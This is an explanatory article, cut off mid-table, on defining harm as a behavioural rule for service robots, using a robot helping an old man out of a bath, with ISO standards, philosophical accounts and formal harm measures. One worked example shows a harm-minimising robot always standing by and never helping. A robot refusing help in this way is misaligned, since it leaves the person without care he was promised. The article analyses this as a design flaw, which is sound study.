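# Defining "harm to humans" as a behavioural rule for service robots

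## What does it mean to give a robot a rule against harming people?

A service robot does useful tasks for people outside manufacturing, for example in a home, hospital, hotel or shop. Its makers usually want it to follow some rule against harming the people around it. The rule can be stated in a few words, but a robot can follow it only once somebody has turned "harm" into something software can check before the robot acts, such as a force, a predicted outcome, or a sentence that an AI model can apply to a camera image. Engineers who write machine-safety standards have worked on this for decades, philosophers and lawyers have argued for longer about what harm is, and AI researchers have more recently begun giving robots written rules.

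Service robots are a wide category. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) includes any robot in personal or professional use that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots and 34.2 million consumer ones in 2025, from a sample of 238 suppliers, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Very few of these robots handle people. For 2024, IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) reports about 20.1 million consumer robots, 97% of them for domestic tasks, and 536 for care at home. Designers therefore have very little experience with robots that pick people up, although they have plenty with robots that work near them.

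### A man, a bath and a robot

Suppose a home robot is helping a frail, unsteady 80-year-old man out of the bath. The robot has to grip him firmly enough to keep him from sliding out of its arms, but a firm grip can bruise him. He may slip when he is halfway over the rim, or decide that he does not want the help.

Leaving him to climb out alone is not a safe default. *Circumstances and outcomes of falls among high risk community-dwelling older adults* covers 1,172 falls by 328 people. Indoor falls in the bathroom were more than twice as likely to cause an injury as those in the living room. But handling him is risky too. *Risk factors for skin tears in the older adults* lists patient handling as one of the recognised causes of skin tears, wounds in which a flap of skin partly or wholly comes away. Ageing also thins the outer layer of the skin.

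Refusal is harder to detect than a fall. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* describes how people with dementia may refuse care by moving away, clamping the jaw or stiffening the body. A robot that listens only for "no" would miss some refusals. In *Autonomy conquers all*, a study of nurses who visit people with dementia at home, one nurse says of patients who will not wash that "we cannot carry them into the shower". A robot strong enough to lift the man out of the bath could also carry an unwilling patient into the shower.

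E-BAR, which the MIT engineers Roberto Bolli and Harry Asada presented in May 2025, is close to the machine in the example. MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* describes it as a set of robotic handlebars on a heavy wheeled base that follows a person from behind. It can carry the person's full weight, and airbags in its arms inflate to catch them without bruising if they fall. In the laboratory it lifted an older volunteer over the lip of a tub. This shows that the lift is possible, but one volunteer is too few to estimate how often it would injure somebody.

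An operator currently steers E-BAR by remote control. Under the ISO vocabulary, which IFR (2026) summarises, a teleoperated manipulator is a "robotic device", not a robot. The distinction matters here because the operator judges when to stop pulling. Bolli and Asada's team plans to automate much of the machine's work, and the software will then need a rule for when to stop.

### Harm, hazard and risk

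Engineers who write such rules mostly start from ISO 12100, *Safety of machinery* (current edition 2010), the general standard for the safe design of machinery. They rely mainly on three of its definitions.

- Harm is "physical injury or damage to health". A torn patch of skin on the man's forearm is a harm.
- A hazard is a "potential source of harm". The robot's closing gripper is a hazard even when nobody is within reach of it. The examples that the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives for the same definition include crushing and drowning hazards, and a bathroom with a lifting robot in it has both.
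- Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A one-in-ten chance of a light bruise is a risk, and so is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken hip. Nobody can rank the two by looking at probability alone or severity alone.

These wordings look stable. *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022), by the consultancy Warren Forensics, quotes them from the published standard, and the same wordings appear in the draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024). The revision is unfinished, though. DIN, the German standards body, took comments on a draft until 14 September 2026 (*Safety of machinery*, 2026).

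When the robot is about to lift, no harm has happened yet. Its software can work only with a hazard and, at best, an estimate of risk, so "do not harm him" becomes in practice "do not take a risk above this level". Somebody has to choose that level, because sensors cannot measure it. The draft revision adds the term "tolerable risk" for it, defined as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

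The ISO 12100 definition of harm is also narrower than the everyday meaning and the definitions many philosophers use. It leaves out damage to domestic animals, property and the environment, so a robot that drops the man's dog has not caused harm under the standard. Humiliating him counts as harm only if it damages his health.

### A constraint or a goal

A designer can include people's safety in a robot's software either as a goal, which the software weighs against other goals, or as a behavioural constraint, a rule that excludes certain actions however useful they would be for the task.

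V(a) is the value of an action *a* to the task, and p(a) is the probability that the action injures a person. A robot with a safety goal picks the action with the highest V(a) − w × p(a), where the weight *w* sets how much an injury counts. A robot with a constraint picks the action with the highest V(a) among those with p(a) at or below a fixed limit.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. A fast lift has a value of 10 and a 5% chance of injury, while a slow lift has a value of 6 and a 1% chance. With a weight of 60 on the chance of injury, the fast lift scores 7 and the slow one 5.4, so the robot chooses the fast lift. With a weight of 200, the fast lift scores 0 and the slow one 4, so the robot chooses the slow lift. But if somebody then decides that speed matters more and raises the value of the fast lift to 15, it wins again, by 5 to 4. A constraint that caps the chance of injury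 at 2% rules out the fast lift in all three cases.

This insensitivity to reward is the main attraction of a constraint, but a constraint gives no guidance when every option breaks the limit. Suppose the man is already slipping, and a hard grab carries a 30% chance of injury while letting go carries 60%. A 2% cap excludes both and leaves the robot with no permitted action, whereas the weighted score still ranks the grab higher. A designer who uses constraints therefore needs a fallback for emergencies, such as "take the least risky action available".

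A constraint still involves trade-offs. A cap of zero would forbid the lift, because no lift is perfectly safe, and whoever chose a cap of 2% over 1% accepted some extra injuries in return for a more useful robot. With a constraint, however, people make the trade-off at the design stage, where others can inspect it, and the robot's software cannot revise it during a lift, even if the task becomes urgent.

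### Three places for the rule

The same rule can be implemented at different levels of a robot's software. The contents list of ISO's draft revision of the service-robot standard, *Robotics* (2024), includes separate clauses on speed control, force control, and autonomous decisions and actions.

The lowest level is the motion controller, the software that turns an intended movement into motor commands many times a second. Here the rule is a limit on speed or force, which standards committees derive from data on pain and injury. A cap on how hard the gripper may press applies whatever the rest of the software does, and an engineer can test it with a gauge. But the controller works from forces, speeds and joint positions, which are not enough to determine whether the gripper is holding a forearm or a rolled towel. The robot would also stay within the cap if it opened the gripper while the man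 was hanging over the rim.

The planner sits above the controller and chooses and orders the robot's actions, such as laying the mat, lowering the arm, waiting for his hand and then lifting. A rule at this level excludes plans based on their predicted results. It might bar any lift until both his feet are flat on the tub floor, or any release before he is standing on the mat. Such a rule covers falls, which a force cap does not, but it can fail to protect him if the planner predicts wrongly.

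Some robots also use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text, to plan or check their actions. Their designers can write rules for the model in ordinary language, and a list of such rules is called a robot constitution. A designer can write "Stop if he pulls away or asks you to stop" without a formula for pulling away, which helps because nobody has a good one. But this rule lacks the certainty of the force cap, because whether the robot stops depends on how the model applies the rule to a particular wet, steamy scene.

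A careful design would use all three levels and ensure that the higher levels cannot change the controller's limits. If the vision-language model misreads a flinch as consent, the controller's cap still keeps the grip gentle, but it cannot prevent a gentle lift that the man did not want.

### Asimov's First Law and an objection to it

The best-known rule of this kind is the fictional First Law of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). It forbids a robot to injure people, and also to let them come to harm by doing nothing. Two further laws require the robot to obey orders and to protect itself, but each applies only when it doesn't conflict with the laws above it. The First Law is therefore a constraint that no order, however important, can outweigh. The clause about inaction adds a duty to step in, which can conflict with the ban on injury. In the bath example, catching the man may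 injure him.

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, held a retreat at which a group of specialists considered what should replace Asimov's laws. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints the group's text. Some of its objections to Asimov's laws are practical. A robot cannot know every way a human might come to harm, and Asimov's own plots depend on loopholes in the laws. The objection the group ranked highest is that Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people, when the proper subjects of any law are the humans who design and use robots.

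The group therefore wrote five rules for people. Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm, except in the interests of national security. They should design robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, to be safe and secure as products, and not to exploit vulnerable users by deception. It should also be possible to find out who is legally responsible for each robot.

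The group is surely right about responsibility. If the robot breaks the man's wrist, blaming the robot compensates nobody and corrects nothing. But the robot still needs a behavioural rule. A manufacturer who accepts the duty to sell a safe bathing robot must decide what the gripper does when the man twists away, and build that decision into the software as a limit, a plan check or an instruction. Boden and colleagues allow for this when they write about designing robot actions to obey human laws. In their example of a conflict, which is similar to the bathing case, a care robot that gathers medical data around the clock must accommodate the person's right to privacy and to refuse treatment.

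The group also held that robots are simply tools. Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Service Robots*, agree that a robot's actions reflect the principles of its designer or manufacturer, but argue that a robot working without an operator is no longer only a tool, because it has behaviour of its own. On either view, whatever the designer owes the man has to be built into the robot beforehand, because the designer won't be in the bathroom.

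### Two ways for a rule to fail

A rule can have loopholes, which are actions that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. For example, a gripper might open to stay under its force cap.

A rule can also be too broad, forbidding actions that its writers would want to allow. Many factory robots shut down as soon as a person comes near, but Salge (2017), in *Asimov's Laws won't stop robots harming humans*, points out that this cannot work for a care robot that may need to catch somebody who is falling. "Don't push humans" is also too broad, since it would stop a robot from shoving a person out of the way of a falling object, which might hurt them, but less than the object would. A ban on contact is ruled out for service robots because ISO accepts in the draft service-robot standard that they require physical contact with people.

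Salge proposes replacing fixed rules with a quantity to maximise, which he and his colleagues call empowerment. It is roughly the ability to affect one's situation, and the robot considers the person's as well as its own. Opening a locked door raises a person's empowerment, restraining them lowers it for a while, and a serious injury may destroy it. This handles the shove well, but it also turns the constraint back into a goal, so the robot may accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. Holding the man against his will removes some of his options for a minute, while a broken hip would remove many for months, and a robot that compares the two could conclude that it should keep holding him. Salge says that much work remains before the method reliably produces safe behaviour.

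Fixing one failure often causes the other. A lower force cap prevents some bruises but makes the man more likely to slide out of the robot's arms, and a higher cap does the reverse. A more detailed rule, such as one with a higher cap during a fall, can reduce both failures, provided the robot can tell a fall from a man sitting back down.

### What a definition has to settle

Turning "do not harm him" into a rule that a robot can apply requires answering five questions, and all five arise in the case of the bath.

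- Which harms count? Torn skin does on any account. Fear, or the indignity of being lifted naked against his will, may not.
- How severe must the harm be? A red mark that fades within the hour is hard to avoid if the robot is to hold him at all.
- How likely must it be? Every lift carries some chance of a fall, and so does every refusal to lift.
- Compared with what? A bruised arm leaves him worse off than if nobody had touched him, and much better off than if he had hit the tiles.
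- Caused by whom? He may fall because the robot let go, because he pulled free, or because the robot stood by while he climbed out alone.

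## What makes an outcome a harm?

If a robot's gripper tears the skin on a man's forearm, the injury is harm under ISO 12100, even if the grip saved him from a fall. Philosophers and lawyers usually use the word more broadly, to mean an effect that leaves a person worse off in some respect that matters. On most of their accounts, whether the man was harmed also depends on what his condition is compared with.

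### Interests, comparisons and bad states

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Feinberg starts from the usual view in legal theory that a person suffers harm when somebody invades one of their interests. People have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Welfare interests, such as health and enough money, are means that people need whatever else they want from life. Ulterior interests are long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Merely wishing for something does not give a person an interest in it. Football fans who have not bet on a match may badly want their team to win, but few have a real stake in the result. For the man in the bath, intact skin and an unbroken hip are clearly welfare interests, while a wish to stay in the warm water for ten more minutes is probably not an interest.

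A designer also needs a test for whether a particular action set back a person's interests. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) compares two tests that Feinberg discussed. The historical test compares a person with how they were before the action, and the counterfactual test compares them with how they would have been without it. In one of Feinberg's examples, somebody wrongfully detains a model, so she misses a beauty pageant that would have won her a million dollars. He held that she is no worse off than before but worse off than she would have been, and he preferred the counterfactual test partly for that reason. Perry prefers the historical test and drops Feinberg's requirement that the harmful act be faulty, since people can hurt others without being at fault. Dropping it suits a rule for robots, because designers want to know about an injury whether or not anybody is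 to blame.

The historical test works badly for people who are already getting worse. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a patient whose disease is progressing and whose doctor slows it down. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before because of the disease, even though the treatment helped. Similarly, a man who has begun to slip may end up worse off than he was a second earlier even if the robot does everything right.

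The counterfactual test is the core of the counterfactual comparative account, which Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, considers probably the most widely held account of harm. On this view, an action harms a person overall if and only if that person would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it. The account is attractive partly because it explains why death is usually a harm. Death deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had.

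Other philosophers reject comparison and hold that some states are bad in themselves, and that harming people means putting them in such a state. Elizabeth Harman's list of bad states includes pain, disease, disability and death. Seana Shiffrin instead identifies harm by a severe clash between a person's condition and their will, which could cover some harms that leave no injury. The ISO definition resembles Harman's list because it names kinds of bad condition without comparing them with anything else. This makes it easy to apply after the event, since a nurse can check the forearm for an injury.

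In *Harm* (2015), Rabenberg gives counterexamples in both directions. A brain injury that reduces a genius to average intelligence surely harms her, although average intelligence is not a bad state. In the other example, a magician gives a new arm to someone who has just lost one, but the arm hurts when its owner raises it. The magician has caused a new and painful condition, yet it seems wrong to call this harm. Harman replies to cases of this kind that a benefactor who makes a bad condition less bad has only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg intends the magic arm to block that reply, since its owner had no painful right arm until the magician supplied it. A robot that catches the man and bruises him is in much the same position as the magician.

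### Pre-emption

Suppose the gripper tears the man's skin, but if the robot had not been holding him, his forearm would have scraped along the tap and torn just as badly. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause produces an injury that a second cause was about to produce anyway. On the counterfactual comparative account, the grip did not harm him, because he would have had an equally bad wound without it. In Carlson's example, somebody breaks your nose with a fist, but if they hadn't, a baseball bat would have hurt you more, so the account counts the punch as a benefit.

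The historical test and the accounts based on bad states both give the expected answer here, because the man's skin was unbroken a moment ago and he now has a wound. Defenders of the counterfactual account need a reply, and Hanna (2015) offers one in *Harm*. He distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in one respect. Invasive surgery that saves a life harms the patient in one respect but benefits them overall. Similarly, the grip harms the man in one respect, by tearing his skin, but not overall, because the tap would have done the same.

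That reply is reasonable for taps, but less convincing when the agent would also have caused the worse alternative. In a case from the literature, an enraged man named Knight chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if he had not been through anger management. It is hard to accept that the choking benefited the philosopher, and Hanna agrees that it did not, provided that Knight acted freely. He therefore revises the account for free acts, and compares the choking with what would have happened if Knight had not tried to hurt the philosopher at all.

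Robot designers face a version of this problem. If a robot's action is compared with whatever the robot would otherwise have done, a manufacturer could make a rough lift count as a benefit by programming an even rougher one as the fallback. Hanna's revision sorts acts by the agent's intentions, which are hard to identify in a robot. Immerman's proposal is easier to apply to robots. He argues that an action harms people if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, a forthcoming paper, would instead give priority to the alternatives that are relevant to the question a situation raises. All three proposals still compare the person's actual condition with a baseline outcome, but they change the baseline.

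Carlson raises a further objection, which matters for any machine that chooses between actions. A darts player can hit either of two boards. Hitting the first wins her $1,000, but if she had missed it, her dart would have landed in an outer ring worth $1,200. Hitting the second wins her $100, and if she had missed it, she would have won nothing. On the counterfactual account, hitting the first board harms her and hitting the second benefits her, even though the first is the better choice. A robot that avoided "harm" in this sense could therefore pick the worse of two actions. The problem arises because each throw is compared with its own baseline, so a designer can avoid it by using the same baseline for every option.

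### Failing to benefit

The other standard test involves withheld benefits. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him, even though Batman seems only to have failed to do him a favour.

Hanna accepts that verdict in some versions of the story. If the Joker talked Batman out of the gift, the Joker harmed Robin slightly by preventing a benefit, and Batman's change of mind had the same effect on Robin. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful only when they also think it wrong. Duncan Purves has tried to separate the cases by distinguishing making something happen from allowing it to happen. *Harming and Failing to Benefit* (2020) argues that this distinction fails when an action leaves somebody very well off but another action would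 have left them even better off. A robot that lifts the man out gently, when it could also have warmed the towel, has made something happen to him but has not harmed him.

Whether a missed benefit counts as a harm is a serious problem for a care robot, because it could always have done more. If every missed benefit were a harm, a rule against harm would require the robot to do the best possible thing at every moment. But if none counted, the robot could watch a person fall without breaking the rule, unless the designer added a separate duty to prevent harm.

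### A formula for harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual comparative account into a quantity a computer can calculate. The method needs a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others and on background factors outside the agent's control. Once the background factors have values, the equations give the outcome of any action, including actions the agent never took.

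For an action whose outcome is already known, and with a list of separate possible outcomes, the harm is:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- *h* is the amount of harm.
- *a* is the action that the agent took, and *ā* is the default action with which one compares it.
- *x* is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot change, such as the man's age.
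- *y* is the outcome that occurred. Y(ā) is the outcome that would have occurred under the default action, and *y′* stands for each value it could have had. The sign Σ means adding up over all of those values.
- *M* is the causal model.
- P(… | …) is the probability of what stands before the bar, given what stands after it.
- *U* is utility, a number for how good the result is for the person affected.
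- max{0, …} replaces negative values with zero, so that cases in which the default would have been worse do not cancel out cases in which it would have been better.

For each way things might have gone under the default action, the formula measures how much better off the person would have been, then averages these losses by probability. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. To judge an action in advance, the agent averages again over the action's possible outcomes.

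### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the 20% who are allergic to it. In their model, the allergy and resistance to treatment 1 are both independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. The results for 100 patients are as follows.

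| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered untreated, and recovers | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and recovers | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and dies | 20 | 10 |
| Would have recovered untreated, and dies | 0 | 10 |
| Total recoveries | 80 | 80 |

If the default is no treatment, and recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, expected harm is the share of patients in the fourth row, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit is the share in the second row, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, and in general will accept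 any increase in harm that brings an equal increase in benefit. Richens and colleagues point out that doctors, however, systematically favour treatment 1.

To fix this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ × h from the utility, where λ (lambda) sets how averse the agent is to causing harm. Any λ above zero makes treatment 1 the better choice. Using a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

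Richens and colleagues prove that simpler fixes, such as giving deaths after treatment 2 a lower score, do not work in general. Their proof covers every "factual" objective, meaning any score that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome that occurred. Suppose outcomes matter enough to the user and the agent has at least two actions besides the default. Then for any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the agent can pick a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative has less expected harm and at least as much expected utility. The theorem does not establish how often such changes would occur in a real bathroom.

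Even so, it applies to an obvious way of programming the bathing robot. A designer might estimate the risk of a lift from how often people had injuries after past lifts, and subtract a penalty for that risk. The penalty would be the same for a bruise the robot caused and one the man would have had anyway.

The formula cannot be calculated from outcome statistics alone. Half of untreated patients recover and a fifth of treated patients die, but these figures do not show how many patients would recover untreated but die if treated. For either treatment, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 20 in every 100. Only the causal model narrows this range, so an error in the model can make the calculated harm wrong.

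### A definition built on causes

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a yes-or-no definition of harm. The definition has three parts, and the tap case shows how they work together.

The first is a causal model, again made of variables and equations. The robot either grips the man's forearm or does not. If it grips, the gripper tears his skin. If it does not, his arm scrapes along the tap. Either injury leaves him with a wound. In fact the robot gripped him, the gripper tore his skin and the scrape never occurred.

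The second part is a contrastive cause, meaning that one action *rather than another* caused one outcome *rather than another*. Both the action and the outcome must have occurred, and the cause must include nothing unnecessary. The main condition is that changing the action would have changed the outcome, though some other variables may be held at their actual values. Here, holding the scrape at "did not happen" and removing the grip leaves the man with no wound, so gripping rather than not gripping caused him to have a wound rather than unbroken skin. This solves the problem of pre-emption, because a second cause that never operated no longer stops the first from counting as a cause.

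The third part is a default utility, a level of well-being to compare the actual outcome with. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse than the default and if taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. If the default is uninjured skin, the grip harmed him. Robin has no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is having none, and he suffers no harm when he doesn't get them. If he were Batman's caddy and had received a set every season, the default could include the clubs, and not getting them would then harm him.

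Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. A self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and slightly injures its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him badly. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which options the modeller includes. The maker of a bathing robot, for example, has an interest in leaving out the option of lifting a person more gently.

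### Where the two definitions disagree

The first dispute is over what the default should be. Richens and colleagues compare with a default *action*, and Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. In their example, a doctor prescribes the recommended drug to a patient who turns out to have a rare and severe allergy. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the formula gives zero harm if prescribing the drug is the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, not a judgement about what is right, and that one should compare the drug with no drug to find out whether it did harm. This answers the objection, but it means the recommended action is sometimes the wrong default.

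The two groups also disagree about causes. The formula alone has the usual trouble with pre-emption, so Richens and colleagues allow a version that counts only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. In the tap example, this version would ignore the path by which the grip prevented the scrape. Beckers and colleagues object that modellers can then choose the paths that give the answer they want. The reply is that the definition of Beckers and colleagues classes too many actions as harmful. Suppose a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had attempted a rescue. Their definition still implies that the officer harmed him, because it allows one to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper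 did not fire, in which case a rescue would have saved him.

A companion paper gives a numerical version of the definition, which compares an action with the best one available. By that standard, treatment 1 is harmful after all. Out of every 100 patients who receive it, 20 die, and 16 of those 20 have no allergy to treatment 2 and would have survived on it.

The formula is easier to use for a robot that has to choose a lift in advance, because it gives an amount of harm and can handle continuous quantities such as force. The definition of Beckers and colleagues requires a search through alternatives and combinations of fixed variables, which they expect to be practical because most models of harm will be small. It seems better suited to investigating after an accident what caused a particular wound. Both approaches require someone to specify the default.

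### Three baselines for one bath

In one version of the bath example, the robot lifts the man out and tears the skin on his forearm. In the other, it stands by while he climbs out alone, and he falls and breaks his hip. The example uses invented utilities for him: 1 for being unhurt, 0.8 for torn skin and 0.2 for a broken hip. It also assumes that, in each version, the other injury would have happened if the robot had made the other choice.

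There are at least three reasonable baselines. The first is the robot doing nothing, which is Immerman's comparison. The second is help from a competent human carer, who would have got the man out unhurt. Perry discusses a similar case of Feinberg's, in which a negligent doctor improves a patient's health but by less than she should have. Feinberg counts the shortfall as harm. The third is the help somebody promised the man, for instance by selling him a bathing robot. Here that is the robot's ordinary lift, which tears his skin. The formula gives these results.

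| Baseline | Utility at the baseline | Robot lifts him and tears his skin | Robot stands by and he breaks his hip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does nothing | 0.2 | No harm (benefit of 0.6) | No harm |
| A competent carer helps | 1 | Harm of 0.2 | Harm of 0.8 |
| The promised lift | 0.8 | No harm | Harm of 0.6 |

With default utilities of 0.2, 1 and 0.8, the definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the same answers about whether there was harm. Under the carer baseline, it also distinguishes harm from strict harm in the case of the torn skin. If the robot could only lift him that way or stand by, the lift harmed him but not strictly, since standing by would have been worse. If it could also have lifted him without tearing his skin, the harm was strict. Beckers and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. There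 too, they find that the answer depends on the default and on whether a gentler rescue was possible.

Immerman would defend the first row. He holds that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, and that breaking a promise need not be a harm. His position is coherent for a philosopher, who can use other moral concepts to explain why neglect is wrong. But on this view, a robot whose only rule is "do not harm" would have no rule against standing by.

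The choice of baseline also changes what the robot does. Suppose the man has a 10% chance of falling and breaking his hip if he climbs out alone, and the lift has an independent 10% chance of tearing his skin. The expected utility of lifting is 0.98 and that of standing by is 0.92, so the lift is better for him on average. If the baseline is "the robot does nothing", the lift causes harm only when his skin tears and he would have climbed out safely. The chance of that is 9% and the loss is 0.2, so the expected harm is 0.018. Standing by causes no harm by definition, so a robot told to minimise harm will never help him.

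Weighing harm against utility does not necessarily solve this. The robot still stands by whenever λ is above about 3.3, and Richens and colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their drug example. With the competent carer as the baseline, the expected harm is 0.02 for lifting and 0.08 for standing by, so the robot lifts him for any non-negative λ. Using the promised lift as the baseline leads to the same choice.

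"Doing nothing" is also hard to define once the lift has begun. Immerman specifies that it means doing nothing during the period of the action in question. If the robot is already holding the man over the rim, doing nothing could mean keeping its arms still or letting go, which would have very different results for him.

Neither formal definition specifies the baseline. Richens and colleagues leave the default action to whoever applies the formula, and Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default utility because they expect reasonable people to disagree. For a robot sold to do a carer's job, the best baseline is probably a competent carer, because both rough handling and failing to help would then count as harm. But real carers tear skin too, so a standard of no injuries is unrealistic. The manufacturer, a standards committee or a regulator has to decide how many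 injuries a competent carer would cause before the robot can be judged against that baseline.

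## How do safety standards turn harm into numbers?

Committees that write robot safety standards avoid most of the argument about baselines by setting limits on things they can measure, such as how hard a gripper presses on a forearm. These limits apply regardless of what would otherwise have happened to the person.

The best-known limits of this kind are in ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence. It sets a maximum force for each of 12 body regions and a maximum pressure for each of 29 points on the body. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), ISO has since copied these limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its safety standard for industrial robot systems. The 2025 revision also treats safety for collaboration as a property of the application, meaning a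 particular robot doing a particular job with a particular tool, and no longer of the robot alone. For example, an arm that is safe when holding a sponge may not be safe when holding a razor.

Both documents apply to factories, and ISO has a separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482. But the experiments behind the factory limits measured how much force people can take before it hurts, which matters for any machine that touches them.

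The limits cover both force and pressure because neither is enough alone. A push of 100 N, roughly the weight of a 10 kg suitcase, is easy to bear from a padded arm but can cut the skin if it comes from a narrow edge. Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe how the two limits combine in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. For a small contact area, such as an edge or corner, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. It rises with the area until it reaches the force limit, which applies to all larger contacts, such as those with blunt surfaces.

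### Why the limits start from pain

ISO defines harm as injury or damage to health, which does not include brief pain. The limits are still based on pain onset, the lowest force or pressure at which a person reports pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. The first is that nobody has accurate data on when mild injury begins, and collecting them would raise ethical problems. The second is that pain begins at lower loads than mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anybody. Zanella and colleagues add that most existing injury data come from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, from which it is hard to tell when a living person starts to bruise.

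In healthy adults the margin between pain and injury seems fairly wide. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. They think engineers should discuss higher limits, because limits based on pain make robots slow. That slowness reduces output in a factory but adds only a few seconds in the bathroom. The delay seems minor, although a very slow lift also keeps the man hanging over the rim for longer.

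### The Mainz study

The pressure limits come from a study that the University of Mainz completed in 2014 for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body, in three rounds. Of the volunteers, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. An algometer pressed a small probe against the skin with steadily rising force, and a pressure-sensitive film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. The threshold was the lowest pressure the volunteer found painful.

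The thresholds varied widely. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N and the middle 80% of values ranged from 9 to 26 N. At the index fingertip of the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 N and the middle 80% ranged from 35 to 102 N. Most of the variation came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, and age made little difference.

Ten volunteers developed tiny bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf, with 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements. The bruises appeared only from the second round onwards, so repeated loading may have contributed. That would matter for a robot that lifts the same man every evening. DGUV concludes that the thresholds are a safe limit for clamping healthy people, but warns that they do not readily apply to sick people.

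Setting one limit from a hundred people's pain thresholds requires choosing a point in the distribution. Behrens and Pliske report that ISO/TS 15066 uses the third quartile, the value that three quarters of the thresholds do not exceed. A robot pressing exactly at the limit would therefore cause pain in about three in four of the people tested, so the limit is more permissive than the phrase "pain onset" suggests. Sparing nine in ten would require the 10th percentile, which is 9 N for the chewing muscle. The third quartile is easier to defend as a limit that prevents injury but allows some pain, and the small number of bruises supports it for healthy adults of working age.

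The force limits have a weaker basis. Behrens and colleagues describe them as preliminary estimates from published literature. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) relates them to the onset of injury instead of pain. The listed forces are for quasi-static contact, which is sustained pressing or clamping. For transient contact, meaning a brief impact from which the body part can recoil, the specification allows twice the force, except on the skull, forehead and face.

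### What later studies measured

Between 2015 and 2019, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues at the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, set out to replace the preliminary limits with measured ones. For clamping, they used the same kind of algometer as the Mainz team. For impacts, they swung a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg against the volunteer, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. Physicians ruled out testing the neck muscle because vital nerves run close to it, so the neck limits are estimates based on another muscle. Behrens and colleagues report about 29,000 measurements on 112 volunteers, with no injuries.

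Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, clamped 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29 at the same 29 points. They recorded when pain began and when each man could bear no more. The table shows the third quartiles, in newtons, for clamping with a blunt surface, next to the specification's limits.

| Point on the body | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Pain onset, Behrens and Pliske | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Maximum bearable pain, Han and colleagues |
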